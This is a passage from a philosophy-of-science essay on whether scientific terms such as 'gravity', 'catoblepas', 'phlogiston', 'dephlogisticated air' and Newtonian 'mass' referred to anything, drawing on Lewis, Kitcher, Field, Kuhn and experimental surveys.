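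Galileo used "heaviness" for whatever makes bodies near the ground fall, and thought it was an internal quality of each body. Newton's gravitational force makes them fall but isn't an internal quality, so on Psillos's account Galileo's word did not refer to it. Rivat thinks this account is too strict in some cases. Newton's gravity acts at a distance, while in general relativity gravitational effects spread from place to place, so the two theories' core descriptions of gravity conflict. But near the Earth, there seems to be good reason to say that "gravity" picks out a real relation between massive bodies in both theories.

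In other cases the account is too lenient. Psillos held that "luminiferous ether", the name for the medium that was supposed to carry light, referred to the electromagnetic field. This required leaving the ether's mechanical nature out of the core description, and Rivat objects that the remaining description might fit quite different things. The account is also hard to apply in practice, because scientists often learn which properties an explanation needed only when a later theory works without some of them, which is too late for anyone answering questions before then. Rivat's remedy is to tie reference to the range of conditions in which a theory is accurate.

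### Lewis's nearest fit

David Lewis, who wrote on the subject from the 1960s to the 1990s, stayed closer to the description theory but made it less strict. He compared a scientific theory to a detective's story about a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill the victim, and describes what each of them did. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who did those things, they are X, Y and Z.

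To apply this to a theory, we write it as one long sentence T(t₁, …, tₙ), where t₁ to tₙ are its new terms and the other words are already understood. We then replace the new terms with variables to get T(x₁, …, xₙ). Any list of *n* things that makes this formula true is a *realization* of the theory. If there is exactly one realization, t₁ names the first thing on the list, t₂ the second, and so on. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, emphasize that the method defines all the terms together. This matters for a word like "belief", because what a belief leads someone to do depends on their desires. For example, a person who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry.

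Few theories are true in every detail, so few have an exact realization. Le Verrier's did not. He put his planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when Neptune is only about 30 times as far, and he made it roughly twice as massive as it is. Lewis therefore allowed for a *near-realization*, something that comes close to fitting what a theory says though nothing fits it exactly. His rule has three parts. The terms name the parts of the nearest near-realization. If nothing comes near enough, they name nothing, as with Vulcan. If two candidates are about equally near, the reference is indeterminate. (In 1970 Lewis had said that terms with more than one realization name nothing, but he later preferred indeterminacy.)

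The rule can work for Jonah if the description includes facts about how people got the name, such as "the man from whom our use of 'Jonah' descends". Philosophers call this *causal descriptivism*. Devitt warns that such descriptions risk being circular, as "the man people refer to as 'Jonah'" plainly is when the aim is to explain reference.

The rule's main weakness is the word "enough", because Lewis gives no measure of nearness. Counting true statements would not provide one, since some statements matter far more than others. "It is a planet", for example, matters more than any number of details about an orbit. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the world and still disagree about whether a word refers.

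### What people say when asked

Most of these arguments rely on philosophers' own judgements about what a word would refer to in an imagined case. In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested whether other people agree. They gave American and Hong Kong undergraduates a story, adapted from Kripke, in which a man called Schmidt discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, and Kurt Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. A character called John has heard only one thing about Gödel, that he made this discovery. They asked the students whether John, when he says "Gödel", is talking about the real discoverer or the man who claimed the credit.

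The causal theory predicts that the name refers to the man who claimed the credit. *Experimental Philosophy of Language* (Hansen, 2015) reports that 58 per cent of the Western students chose him, against 29 per cent of the East Asian students. In a version with a Chinese astronomer, the figures were 55 and 32 per cent. *What is in a name* (2018) found the same difference between American and Chinese children by the age of seven. But the two groups did not differ significantly on stories modelled on Jonah, which are closer to reference failure because nobody fits the description.

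Max Deutsch objected that "talking about" might mean either the person John has in mind or the person the name stands for. That could explain some of the variation in answers, though specialists disagree as well. In a later survey by Machery, 86 per cent of philosophers of language and semanticists gave the causal answer, compared with 69 per cent of researchers in other branches of linguistics. Mallon, Machery and colleagues argued in 2009 that such variation undermines any argument that assumes one theory of reference to reach a further conclusion, such as one about what exists.

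Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that words for natural kinds refer descriptively in some conversations and causally in others. Their experiments used the catoblepas, a beast that old books describe as having scales and a bull's head. In their story, these descriptions came from reports of wildebeest. People tended to say that catoblepas did not exist, but less often if they had first read about early scientists who were talking about triceratops despite holding many false beliefs about them. People also agreed more with "'Catoblepas' refers to wildebeests" than with "Catoblepas exist", which is odd, because if the word refers to wildebeest, then catoblepas exist.

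Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, hoped that a better test would vindicate the causal theory. They asked 80 people what textbooks should say about catoblepas, so that participants would use the word themselves. Of the 53 usable answers, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 did not. Among other participants, 34 of 38 agreed with the statement "Catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described in the Middle Ages", and 33 of 40 agreed with "Catoblepas did not really exist". When 62 people judged both statements, half contradicted themselves, nearly all by agreeing with both.

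Devitt and Porter attribute the results to the tests themselves. Participants had never seen the word before and had to judge a fanciful story, so they may not have been competent with the word. This limits what the results show about a chemist of 1780, who had used "phlogiston" for years.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, avoided the problem by using familiar words. They recruited 600 people online, gave each a Twin Earth story about water, gold or tigers, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. When the liquid looked and behaved like water but had a different chemical make-up, 25 per cent chose Putnam's answer that it is not water, and 21 per cent said that it is. The other 54 per cent said that it is water in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, not truly water. This mixed answer was also the most popular for gold (68 per cent)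 and tigers (42 per cent).

People may readily agree that there is "a sense in which" almost anything is true. Tobia and colleagues also accept that some participants may have used the mixed answer to say that the liquid was a borderline case. In a 2009 study by Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues, only 17 per cent chose "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" in a similar case. Tobia and colleagues found stronger evidence in experiments that varied the setting and offered no mixed answer. Participants were more willing to count the Twin Earth substance or animal as the real thing when a town's rules were at issue than when a university science department needed specimens. The same happened with genetically modified salmon, both among online participants and among 193 graduate students at elite universities.

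Even if such judgements don't settle what words refer to, they show how askers are likely to take an answer. The purpose of a question is good evidence of which reading the asker wants. A town clerk who asks whether a pool of XYZ counts as water probably cares about drowning, but a chemist probably doesn't. When the purpose doesn't settle the reading, asking people what they meant may not help much, since half of Devitt and Porter's participants accepted both readings without noticing a conflict. A yes or no is therefore a poor answer to "Did catoblepas exist?" It is better to say that medieval writers saw wildebeest and described them badly, and that no animal has ever had the scales and poisonous breath they reported, because that is true on either theory of reference.

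## Did "phlogiston" and "dephlogisticated air" refer to anything?

Chemists also used the word "phlogiston" to form other terms, such as "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for the gas now called oxygen, which he collected in jars and tested with candles and mice. Priestley used this term to report things that were true, even though it seems to describe nothing, since there is no phlogiston for air to lose.

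### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl and his followers believed that burning bodies release phlogiston. They considered phlogiston a *principle*, which Sankey explains in *Translation Failure Between Theories* as a basic constituent that gives a body some property, in this case the power to burn. They said a candle in a closed jar soon goes out because the air has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold.

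Most metals turn into a dull powder, called a *calx*, when heated in air. According to the phlogiston theory, a metal is a calx combined with phlogiston, and heating drives the phlogiston out. Heating the calx with charcoal, which the theory says is rich in phlogiston, puts it back and restores the metal. Stahl could also turn the ash that forms on molten tin back into tin by stirring in oil, pitch or fat. It looked very much as if he was moving a real substance from one body to another.

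Phlogiston theory had trouble explaining weight. A metal that loses phlogiston when it becomes a calx should get lighter, but the calx weighs more than the metal. Chemists had known this about some metals since before Stahl, and in 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that it was true of metals in general. He suggested that phlogiston had buoyed the metal up because it is lighter than air. A better reply was that the metal loses phlogiston and takes up something heavier from the air at the same time. This fits the weights, but leaves it unclear why phlogiston is still needed.

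### One gas, two names

On 1 August 1774 Priestley used a twelve-inch lens to focus sunlight on mercury calx in an upturned vessel filled with mercury, and the calx gave off a gas. A candle burned in it "with a remarkably vigorous flame", he wrote in the account reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, and he could not explain why. He did not suspect that the gas was fit to breathe until the following March. He then shut a full-grown mouse in a small quantity of it. The mouse lasted half an hour, where it would have lasted about a quarter of an hour in the same amount of common air. He took it out apparently dead, but it revived by the fire. The gas it had been breathing still tested better than fresh common air.

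Priestley reasoned from the theory that if air supports flames and animals by absorbing their phlogiston, the best air must have the least phlogiston to begin with. He therefore called the gas "dephlogisticated air". The name fit his experiment less well than his theory, because his vessel had contained no air that could have lost phlogiston, and the calx had turned back into mercury without charcoal to supply any.

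Priestley had described the gas to Antoine Lavoisier in Paris in October 1774. Lavoisier, in *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals*, reported heating an ounce of mercury calx with charcoal and another ounce without it. With charcoal he got "fixed air", now carbon dioxide, which killed animals and put out candles. Without charcoal he got Priestley's gas, and the calx lost 54 of its 576 grains in weight as it turned into mercury. He concluded that a metal combines with this gas when it becomes a calx. In modern notation, the two reactions are:

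- with charcoal, 2HgO + C → 2Hg + CO₂
- without charcoal, 2HgO → 2Hg + O₂

The weight of a calx was no longer a puzzle. In a later memoir (reprinted by Le Moyne College), Lavoisier argued that metals turn to calx only in "pure air", his name for oxygen at the time. In *Reflections on Phlogiston*, he said he had deduced all his explanations from one principle about this gas.

Lavoisier had not understood the gas at once either. In the memoir he read in April 1775, he took it to be ordinary air in a purer state, and he did not call it a portion of the air until the revised version of 1778. He later named it "oxygen", meaning "acid-generator", because he believed that every acid contained it. He was wrong, since hydrochloric acid contains none, but "oxygen" kept its referent, as "atom" did.

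### Kitcher's account, use by use

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978, and again with changes in 1993, that some of Priestley's uses of "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen and others to nothing. Both simpler answers have problems. If the term never referred, Priestley made no true statements with it about the gas in his jars. If it always referred to oxygen, he was talking about oxygen even when he meant whatever air had the least phlogiston in it.

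Brigandt (2005), in *An Alternative to Kitcher’s Theory of Conceptual Progress*, describes Kitcher's account, which starts from a single use of a word. An event fixed what that use refers to. The speaker may have had a sample to hand and meant "this stuff", may have meant whatever fits a certain description, or may have borrowed the word from earlier speakers. When more than one of these is possible, the speaker's dominant intention on that occasion determines which one applies. The word's *reference potential* is the set of all the ways its uses can get a referent.

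Scientists normally assume that all these ways lead to the same thing. Priestley assumed that the gas in his jar was air without phlogiston, so he saw no need for two words. Because he was wrong, his uses of the word divide. (Each use still refers to one thing or to nothing, unlike in Hartry Field's theory of partial reference, where a single use can be shared between several things.)

Here is how the account applies to four of Priestley's claims, in paraphrase:

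| Claim | What fixes the reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A mouse lived for half an hour in dephlogisticated air. | The gas in the jar | Oxygen, and the claim is true |
| Burning loads the air with phlogiston until nothing more will burn in it. | The description "what all burning bodies give off" | Nothing, and the claim is not true |
| Dephlogisticated air contains less phlogiston than any other air. | The description "air that has lost its phlogiston" | Nothing, and the claim is not true |
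| Lead calx turns into lead by absorbing phlogiston. | Either the gas in the jar or the old description | Hydrogen or nothing |

In his report of the mouse, Priestley wrote "this air", which makes it especially clear that he was referring to a sample. "Not true" is meant to cover both Russell's view that a simple sentence is false if its subject describes nothing that exists, and Strawson's view that such a sentence is neither true nor false.

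The claim about lead comes from a 1783 experiment, when Priestley thought that phlogiston was "inflammable air", or hydrogen. He heated lead calx in a jar of the gas, which vanished as the metal appeared. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* quotes his conclusion that the calx was "actually imbibing something from the air", and that this could only be what chemists had unanimously called phlogiston. He plainly meant both the gas in the jar, which was hydrogen, and the substance other chemists had always called phlogiston, which does not exist. He was also mistaken about where the hydrogen went. It had combined with oxygen from the calx to make water, which he missed at first because he had done the experiment over water.

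### What settles which use is which?

Kitcher's account needs one of Priestley's intentions to be dominant. Stathis Psillos objected in 1997 that often none is. According to Brigandt, Psillos thinks that people's intention to refer to a particular thing and their intention to refer to whatever fits a description are usually too interwoven to separate. Priestley had no reason to rank his intentions because he believed that they picked out the same gas. Psillos adds that Priestley would have made the same judgements about the gas whichever intention we credit him with, so the distinction doesn't help explain them.

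Critics call the general difficulty the *discrimination problem*. Something must make one use of a term refer to oxygen and another refer to nothing, but each obvious candidate has problems.

An interpretation of Priestley should rest on what he could have had in mind. Sorting his sentences by whether they are true of oxygen makes his success in referring depend on what a modern reader believes.

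The jar contained oxygen, whatever anyone believed about it. But oxygen is also a gas, a chemical element and something that animals can breathe, and contact with the jar alone doesn't determine which of these kinds "dephlogisticated air" names. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as".

The last candidate is what Priestley would have said if he had learned the truth. There may be no fact about that, and even if there is, it's unclear why it should settle what he was referring to in 1775. His actual conduct gives Kitcher little support, since Priestley knew Lavoisier's case well and was still defending phlogiston in 1796.

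The qua problem has a partial solution. Sankey points out that someone who names a sample can also say what sort of thing they are naming, as in "this kind of air". In Priestley's case, though, the category was part of the mistake. Phlogiston chemists thought that air was a single element and that the new gases were varieties of it that differed in their phlogiston and impurities, so to them "this kind of air" meant a variety of air rather than a separate chemical substance.

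Kitcher's defenders might do better to concede that many uses of these terms are indeterminate in reference and insist that some are clear. Priestley's mouse was breathing oxygen, and it would be unreasonable to deny that his report was about that gas. Such clear cases are enough for someone who wants to know which of Priestley's results to trust, though they are far from a general theory of how his words got their referents.

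According to Sankey, even a perfect sorting of Priestley's uses of "dephlogisticated air" would not be a translation. Suppose an editor replaced the term with "oxygen" in some of Priestley's sentences and marked it as referring to nothing in others. The edited text would lose Priestley's assumption that he was discussing one kind of thing throughout, which was why he used one term. Sankey concludes that later chemists can check Priestley's claims against their own without having a term that means what his did.

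Brigandt's more basic complaint is that reference potential leaves out what concepts are for. We credit people with different concepts to explain why they reason differently and choose different experiments. In Kitcher's 1993 version, a way of referring includes the whole causal chain back to the first sample. A chemist may know nothing about most of that chain, so it can't explain how the chemist thinks. Knowing that Priestley and Lavoisier were talking about the same gas also doesn't explain why a chemist of the time had good reason to change sides. Brigandt would define a concept by the inferences and explanations it supports, and he develops this idea for the concept of a gene.

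The concept of phlogiston supported good inferences, although phlogiston does not exist. A chemist who had the concept could infer that fat would restore a calx if charcoal did, and that a mouse would spoil the air in a jar much as a candle does. Kitcher could fairly answer that he aimed only to show that chemists with rival theories could still talk about the same things. A list of useful inferences does not show which of Priestley's sentences were true.

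### Did chemists give up phlogiston too soon?

James Ladyman uses successes like these to argue that some of the theory's central terms refer. Phlogiston chemists classed burning, the calcination of metals and breathing as losses of phlogiston, and treated the recovery of a metal from its calx as the reverse process. Modern chemists class the same changes as oxidation and call the reverse reduction. Ladyman concludes that the theory described part of the world's real causal structure, which fits structural realism, the view that relations survive a change of theory better than things do.

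"Loses phlogiston" has a rough modern counterpart, "is oxidized", but it's harder to find one for "phlogiston" itself. The best candidate is probably the electron, because a metal loses electrons when it oxidizes. Hasok Chang has described phlogiston as a forerunner of the idea of free electrons. But the electrons stay in the calx, attached to the oxygen, whereas Stahl's phlogiston was supposed to escape. Stahl's followers also regarded charcoal as almost pure phlogiston, which it could not be if phlogiston were electrons.

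Chang argued in 2012 that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early and should have let the theory develop alongside Lavoisier's. Part of his case is that Lavoisier's theory had comparable failures, and *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* describes several. Lavoisier thought that the heat of a fire was caloric escaping from oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without any gas around it, because the oxygen it uses is already in the solid. He also expected chemists to eventually extract oxygen from hydrochloric acid, which contains none. In 1784, Henry Cavendish worked out a phlogiston theory that seemed to explain the experiments equally well. He took hydrogen to be water with extra phlogiston and oxygen to be water without its phlogiston, so exploding them together would produce water. He thought it would be very hard to decide between this theory and Lavoisier's by experiment.

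Chang supports his doubts about a sudden switch by listing two dozen chemists and natural philosophers who resisted Lavoisier or remained undecided. The list is slightly inflated as evidence about the years after Lavoisier's 1789 textbook, because Carl Wilhelm Scheele, Torbern Bergman and Pierre-Joseph Macquer had all died by then.

*Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks* (Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb, 2026) gives a rough idea of the timing in Britain. It examines chemists' vocabulary in 2,337 Royal Society texts from the 1750s to the 1800s that contained terms relevant to the discovery of oxygen. For each decade, a program sorted the words into six topics according to which words tended to occur together. In the 1780s one topic centred on "air", with "acid" among its ten most typical words. By the 1800s "acid" was at the centre and "oxygen" had appeared among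 the top fifty, while "calx" and "phlogiston" had dropped out. The texts also became harder to divide into separate groups.

Word counts like these can't show whether a word referred to anything, and the collection leaves out everything Lavoisier published in French. The counts do suggest that chemists did more than replace "phlogiston" or "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen". They also reorganized related words around acids, the subject on which Lavoisier's theory of oxygen was mistaken.

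Chang's argument is weakest on the phlogiston theories themselves. He finds no contradictions in Cavendish's. But Cavendish explained several different reactions between 1784 and 1785, and it's possible to write down what "adding phlogiston" amounts to in each. Let φ stand for phlogiston, O for oxygen and W for water:

- turning nitrous fumes into nitrous air: φ = −O
- turning a calx into a metal: φ = −O + W
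- turning nitrous acid into nitrogen: φ = −O − W
- turning nitrous acid into the simplest nitrous fume: φ = −W

Comparing the equations for nitrous air and for metals gives W = 0. The equation for the simplest fume then gives φ = 0, and so O = 0. The four explanations are consistent only if phlogiston, oxygen and water are all nothing. Cavendish never wrote the explanations as equations, and he noticed only part of the difficulty.

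Other phlogiston chemists rejected his theory and disagreed with each other. Macquer decided in 1778 that phlogiston was the matter of light. Richard Kirwan held that it was solid hydrogen, and that it combined with oxygen in a calx to make fixed air. He gave up phlogiston in 1791. Priestley had described dephlogisticated air as nitrous acid and earth in 1775, and by 1790 he thought it was about nine-tenths water. The historian Hermann Kopp wrote in 1845 that the phlogiston chemists of this period agreed only that something called phlogiston existed.

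Chang replies that disagreement among a theory's supporters does not make any one of them irrational, and that Lavoisier's side was divided too. That is a fair point about individuals, but each version of the phlogiston theory also had serious problems of its own, and hardly any could be tested. Chemists could use weighing to check Lavoisier's account of what calces and water are made of, and they could keep that account when they dropped his ideas about heat and acids.

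Chang's own attempt to revive Cavendish's theory runs into the same difficulty with weight. He reads phlogiston as electrons, so that hydrogen is water plus electrons, and points to what happens at the negative electrode when a current splits water:

4H₂O + 4e⁻ → 2H₂ + 4OH⁻

The equation does have water and electrons on one side and hydrogen on the other. But Chang has to treat the hydroxide ions (OH⁻) as a by-product, and they make up about 94 per cent of the reaction's products by weight.

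Because the late theories differed so much, "phlogiston" may have referred to something for one chemist and not for another. Stahl held that nobody could collect phlogiston and that chemists knew of it only from its passage between bodies, so he had no sample that could fix what the word referred to. Kirwan, however, could fill a jar with what he called phlogiston. When he said, with that gas in front of him, that phlogiston was lighter than air, he was arguably making a true statement about hydrogen. A modern chemist could correct Kirwan, though not Stahl, by telling him that his phlogiston is hydrogen and that pure metals don't contain it.

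## What did "mass" refer to in Newtonian physics?

Newtonian physicists never disagreed about mass the way phlogiston chemists disagreed about phlogiston. For two centuries they measured it in the same few ways and got the same results, nearly all of which physicists still accept. So "mass" was not an empty term, but rest mass and relativistic mass each match only part of what Newtonians believed about mass.

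Fleisner (2012), in *La referencia del término de magnitud física "masa"*, finds three ideas of mass in Newton's *Principia*. Mass is the amount of matter in a body, which Newton defined by its density and volume together. It is also the body's resistance to changes in its motion, and the property that gravity acts on in proportion. Newtonians treated these as one quantity, since a body's resistance to a push and its response to gravity always gave the same number. Three of their beliefs about this quantity cause the trouble:

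- A body's mass is the same for all observers, however fast they are moving past it.
- The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts.
- A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity.

(Momentum is what bodies exchange when they collide, and its total stays the same if no outside force acts on them.) In relativity, no single quantity satisfies all three beliefs.

### Rest mass and relativistic mass

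*Rest mass*, m₀, is the mass that someone travelling with a body would measure. Any other observer can calculate it from the body's total energy E, its momentum p and the speed of light c:

m₀ = √(E² − p²c²) / c²

*Relativistic mass*, M, is the body's total energy divided by c², and it grows with the body's speed v:

M = E/c² = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

If a body with a rest mass of 1 kg passes us at 0.6 times the speed of light, its relativistic mass for us is 1 kg/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1 kg/0.8 = 1.25 kg. For an observer travelling with it, its relativistic mass is 1 kg. We and that observer agree only about its rest mass.

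Relativistic mass fits the Newtonian formula for momentum, mass times velocity, better than rest mass does. The body's momentum is Mv, which is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 in units of a kilogram times the speed of light. Its rest mass times its velocity is only 0.6. The total of this smaller quantity can change in a collision, so calling it "momentum" would defeat the purpose of having the concept.

Now suppose two of these bodies fly in opposite directions, each at 0.6 of the speed of light. Their relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kg. Their rest masses add up to 2 kg, but the rest mass of the pair is 2.5 kg, because the two momenta cancel, leaving p at zero for the pair, and the formula for rest mass then gives E/c². A review of research on physics teaching, *Learning and teaching Einstein's Theory of Special Relativity* (2020), gives the general rule that a system's rest mass amounts to its total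 energy in the frame of its centre of mass. If the bodies collided head-on and stuck together, the resulting motionless lump would have a rest mass of 2.5 kg.

Relativistic mass is additive and gives the right momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it varies between observers. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but it isn't additive and doesn't give the right momentum. No other quantity could have all three properties, because any quantity that gives the right momentum when multiplied by velocity must equal relativistic mass, and so must vary between observers.

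Newtonians could hardly have noticed the difference between the two masses. At the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 km/s, they differ by about 5 parts in a billion, or 5 micrograms in a kilogram.

### Field's partial reference

The philosopher Hartry Field discussed this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton's claim that mass is the same for everyone is true only of rest mass, while his claim about momentum is true only of relativistic mass. Field saw no basis for saying that Newton's "mass" referred to one rather than the other. But he also wanted to count many of Newton's statements as true, such as a report that an object on a balance had a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms, and they could not be true if "mass" referred to nothing.

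His solution was *partial reference*. Newton's word referred partly to rest mass and partly to relativistic mass, so "it didn't fully (or determinately) denote either" (quoted in Rivadulla 2004, *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*). To check whether a sentence containing such a word is true, we assign the word each of its partial referents in turn, using the same one throughout the sentence.

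- If the sentence is true on every assignment, it is true.
- If it is false on every assignment, it is false.
- If it is true on some and false on others, it is neither true nor false.

Here are the results for some Newtonian claims:

| Claim | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mass of this stone is between 1.21 and 1.22 kg. | True | True | True |
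| Momentum is mass times velocity. | False | True | Neither |
| Mass is the same in all frames. | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same in all frames. | False | False | False |

The last verdict may seem strange because we expect a false "and" sentence to have a false part. Suppose a shopkeeper mistakes twin sisters for one customer, whom he calls Anna. One twin is a dentist and the other plays the cello. There is no good answer to whether Anna is a dentist, or to whether she plays the cello. But "Anna is a dentist who plays the cello" is false, because neither twin is both. Similarly, a modern physicist can tell a Newtonian that his two beliefs about mass cannot both be right, even if the physicist cannot say which one is wrong.

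Field distinguishes this from ambiguity. A modern physicist who uses "mass" for both quantities means one or the other on each occasion. Newton could not have meant one rather than the other, because he did not know there were two. Kitcher's method of sorting Priestley's uses one by one would therefore not help much here. Priestley sometimes had a jar of oxygen in front of him and sometimes had only a theory, whereas every stone Newton weighed had both a rest mass and a relativistic mass.

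In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field gives an earlier example of this indeterminacy. People before Newton did not distinguish mass from weight, and did not need to, because the two are almost exactly proportional on the Earth's surface. A ten-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a five-kilogram rock on the Earth but weighs about a third as much. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the rock on the Moon is "heavier" in their sense of the word. But he finds it "hard to swallow" that they never said anything true when they called one thing heavier than another. On his account, Newton in effect discovered that "heavier" was indeterminate, and Einstein then discovered the same about "more massive".

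David Papineau objected in 1979 that this might go on for ever. Field himself suspects that many current terms are indeterminate too. If "rest mass" is one of them, physicists can't use it to show that any of Newton's statements were definitely true. The objection has some force against exact laws, because a small difference between candidates could make them false. It has much less force against the report about the stone, which allows a range of nearly one per cent and stays true as long as every future candidate for "mass" gives a figure within that range.

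Papineau argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996) that scientists' definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise about which assumptions they include, but that this does not normally make reference indeterminate. "Mass" would be an exception if Field is right, because what it refers to would depend on whether its definition includes the rule about momentum.

### Did Newton simply mean rest mass?

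John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in their 1977 paper "Against Indeterminacy". They accepted that partial reference was possible in principle but denied that Newton's "mass" was a case of it. They saw strong evidence that his word referred to the same thing as the modern term "proper mass", another name for rest mass.

Rest mass looks better when time is treated as a fourth dimension, and Rivadulla sets out the mathematics. A body's ordinary velocity has three spatial components. Its *four-velocity* adds a component for time, and physicists calculate it using the time that passes on a clock carried by the body. Rest mass times four-velocity gives the body's energy and momentum together. So momentum is rest mass times velocity, provided that "velocity" means four-velocity. If a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moves at 0.6 of the speed of light, its clock runs at 0.8 of the normal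 rate, so it covers 0.75 light-seconds for every second on that clock. Multiplying its rest mass by this 0.75 light-seconds per second gives the correct momentum.

This moves the problem from "mass" to "velocity". Newton believed in one time for everyone, so he had no reason to distinguish a second on an observer's clock from a second on the moving body's clock. If anything, Newtonian practice favours the observer's clock, since astronomers timed the planets from observatories. Using four-velocity also doesn't make rest mass additive, since the two bodies flying apart still have rest masses of 1 kg each and a joint rest mass of 2.5 kg.

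In Lewis's terms, the dispute is about whether rest mass is clearly the nearest fit to Newtonian theory or only about as near as relativistic mass. Earman and Fine have the better case for a single particle, since Newtonians thought of mass as belonging to the body itself, independent of the observer. Their case is weaker for bodies with parts, whose rest mass can exceed the sum of their parts' rest masses. Newton defined mass as a quantity of matter, and it is hard to see how a body could contain more matter than its parts do together.

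In 1980, Robert Nola used Kripke and Putnam's causal theory to argue for constant reference. If "mass" names whatever makes a cart resist a push, Newton and Einstein could have been talking about the same thing. But that does not tell us which thing it was, because a cart at rest has both a rest mass and a relativistic mass, and the two are equal. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao builds on Nola's work and argues that a causal description can stay exactly true through a change of theory if it includes the experimental conditions. For "mass", those conditions are part of the difficulty, because the Newtonians experimented only on slow bodies.

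A supporter of Nola could add that relativistic mass is rest mass multiplied by a factor that depends on the observer, so rest mass is what the body itself contributes. This is a good reason to prefer rest mass for an electron, but a weaker one for a hot stone, whose rest mass depends partly on how fast its atoms are moving.

Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, defends constant reference without relying on any particular theory of reference. He compares identifying what a term refers to with counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and the bag weighs 51, we infer that there are ten coins, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. He argues that Newton's errors about mass likewise don't matter as long as no similar property is a better candidate. Both theories give the Moon the same mass, apart from differences that physicists can hardly measure, and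 Norton takes this to be enough for "mass" to refer to the same property in both.

This works well against the idea that every change of theory changes the referent, but Field's problem is that "mass" has two candidate referents with nearly the same value. The Moon moves around the Earth at about 1 km/s, which makes its relativistic mass about six parts in a trillion, or some 400 million tonnes, greater than its rest mass. Nobody could have detected the difference, so nothing the Newtonians did with the Moon could have determined which of the two masses they were referring to.

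### Kuhn and Feyerabend: neither of them

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, denied that Newton's term "mass" referred to any quantity in Einstein's theory. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he wrote that "Newtonian mass is conserved; Einsteinian is convertible with energy", and that the two must not be considered the same even at low speeds. Paul Feyerabend argued that classical mass belongs to the body itself, while relativistic mass is a relation between the body and a frame of reference. According to Rivadulla, Feyerabend also refused to equate classical mass with rest mass.

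These contrasts are less sharp than they look. In the head-on collision, the rest mass and the total relativistic mass of the whole system are both 2.5 kg before and after. The sum of the separate bodies' rest masses, however, rises from 2 kg to 2.5 kg. So rest mass is conserved for the system as a whole, but it isn't additive. Feyerabend's contrast fits relativistic mass but not rest mass, which doesn't depend on the frame.

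Kuhn gave a better argument later, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, based on how students learn the word. They can't learn "mass" in its Newtonian sense from a definition. They learn it along with "force" and "weight", by seeing examples and applying laws to them. Kuhn describes two routes:

- A teacher presents Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, as part of what "mass" means. Students can then measure masses by pushing things, and they learn the law of gravity as a discovery.
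- A teacher presents the law of gravity as part of what "mass" means. Students can then measure masses by gravitational attraction, and they learn the second law as a discovery.

Students from the two routes pick out the same things and accept the same laws, so they understand each other perfectly. They would differ only if an observation contradicted the theory. If the Moon's orbit didn't match it, for example, students from the first route could consider changing the law of gravity but not the second law, and those from the second route could do the reverse. Neither group could change both laws and still use "mass" as they had learned it. Kuhn thinks Einstein's theory required changing both. He holds that some symbols in its equations apply to nature differently than they do in Newton's, so no exact translation is possible, even though the equations may look like revised versions of Newton's.

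The second law shows what he means. In relativity, the ratio of force to acceleration depends on the direction of the push. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of the speed of light resists a sideways push as if its mass were 1.25 kg, and a push along its path as if it were about 1.95 kg. Someone who had learned "mass" as the ratio of force to acceleration would find that a fast body has no single mass.

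Kuhn thinks modern physicists can understand Newton by learning his vocabulary as they would a foreign language, if they keep it apart from their own. Failure to translate Newton's "mass" into modern terms does not show that the word had no referent in modern physics. We can use Field's rules to evaluate Newton's sentences without having a modern word that means what "mass" meant to him. Levin (1979) argues in *On Theory-Change and Meaning-Change* that supporters of one theory can refer to the facts behind a rival theory even if the two sides share no neutral language for observations. For example, a physicist of either period could talk about whatever makes this stone balance those brass weights.

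The view that "mass" referred to neither quantity also has implausible consequences. Devitt traces it to the idea that the reference of each term in a theory depends on its connections with all the theory's other terms. If that were right, a mistake anywhere in the theory would leave every term in it without a referent, and Newton's reports about ordinary stones would be no truer than Stahl's about phlogiston. Kuhn avoids this result by saying that a theory describes its own reality, but a difference of 5 micrograms in a kilogram is weak grounds for such a strong claim.

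### Physicists give up relativistic mass

Physicists have come to use "mass" mostly for rest mass. Einstein wrote to Lincoln Barnett in 1948 that it was "not proper" to speak of the mass M of a moving body, because "no clear definition can be given". Petkov objects in *On Relativistic Mass* that the usual English translation of the letter is misleading, and that Einstein never wrote of introducing only rest mass. But in the corrected translation that Rivadulla quotes, Einstein still prefers to restrict himself to rest mass. In 1989 the physicist Lev Okun said that there is only one mass in physics and that it does not depend on the frame of reference.

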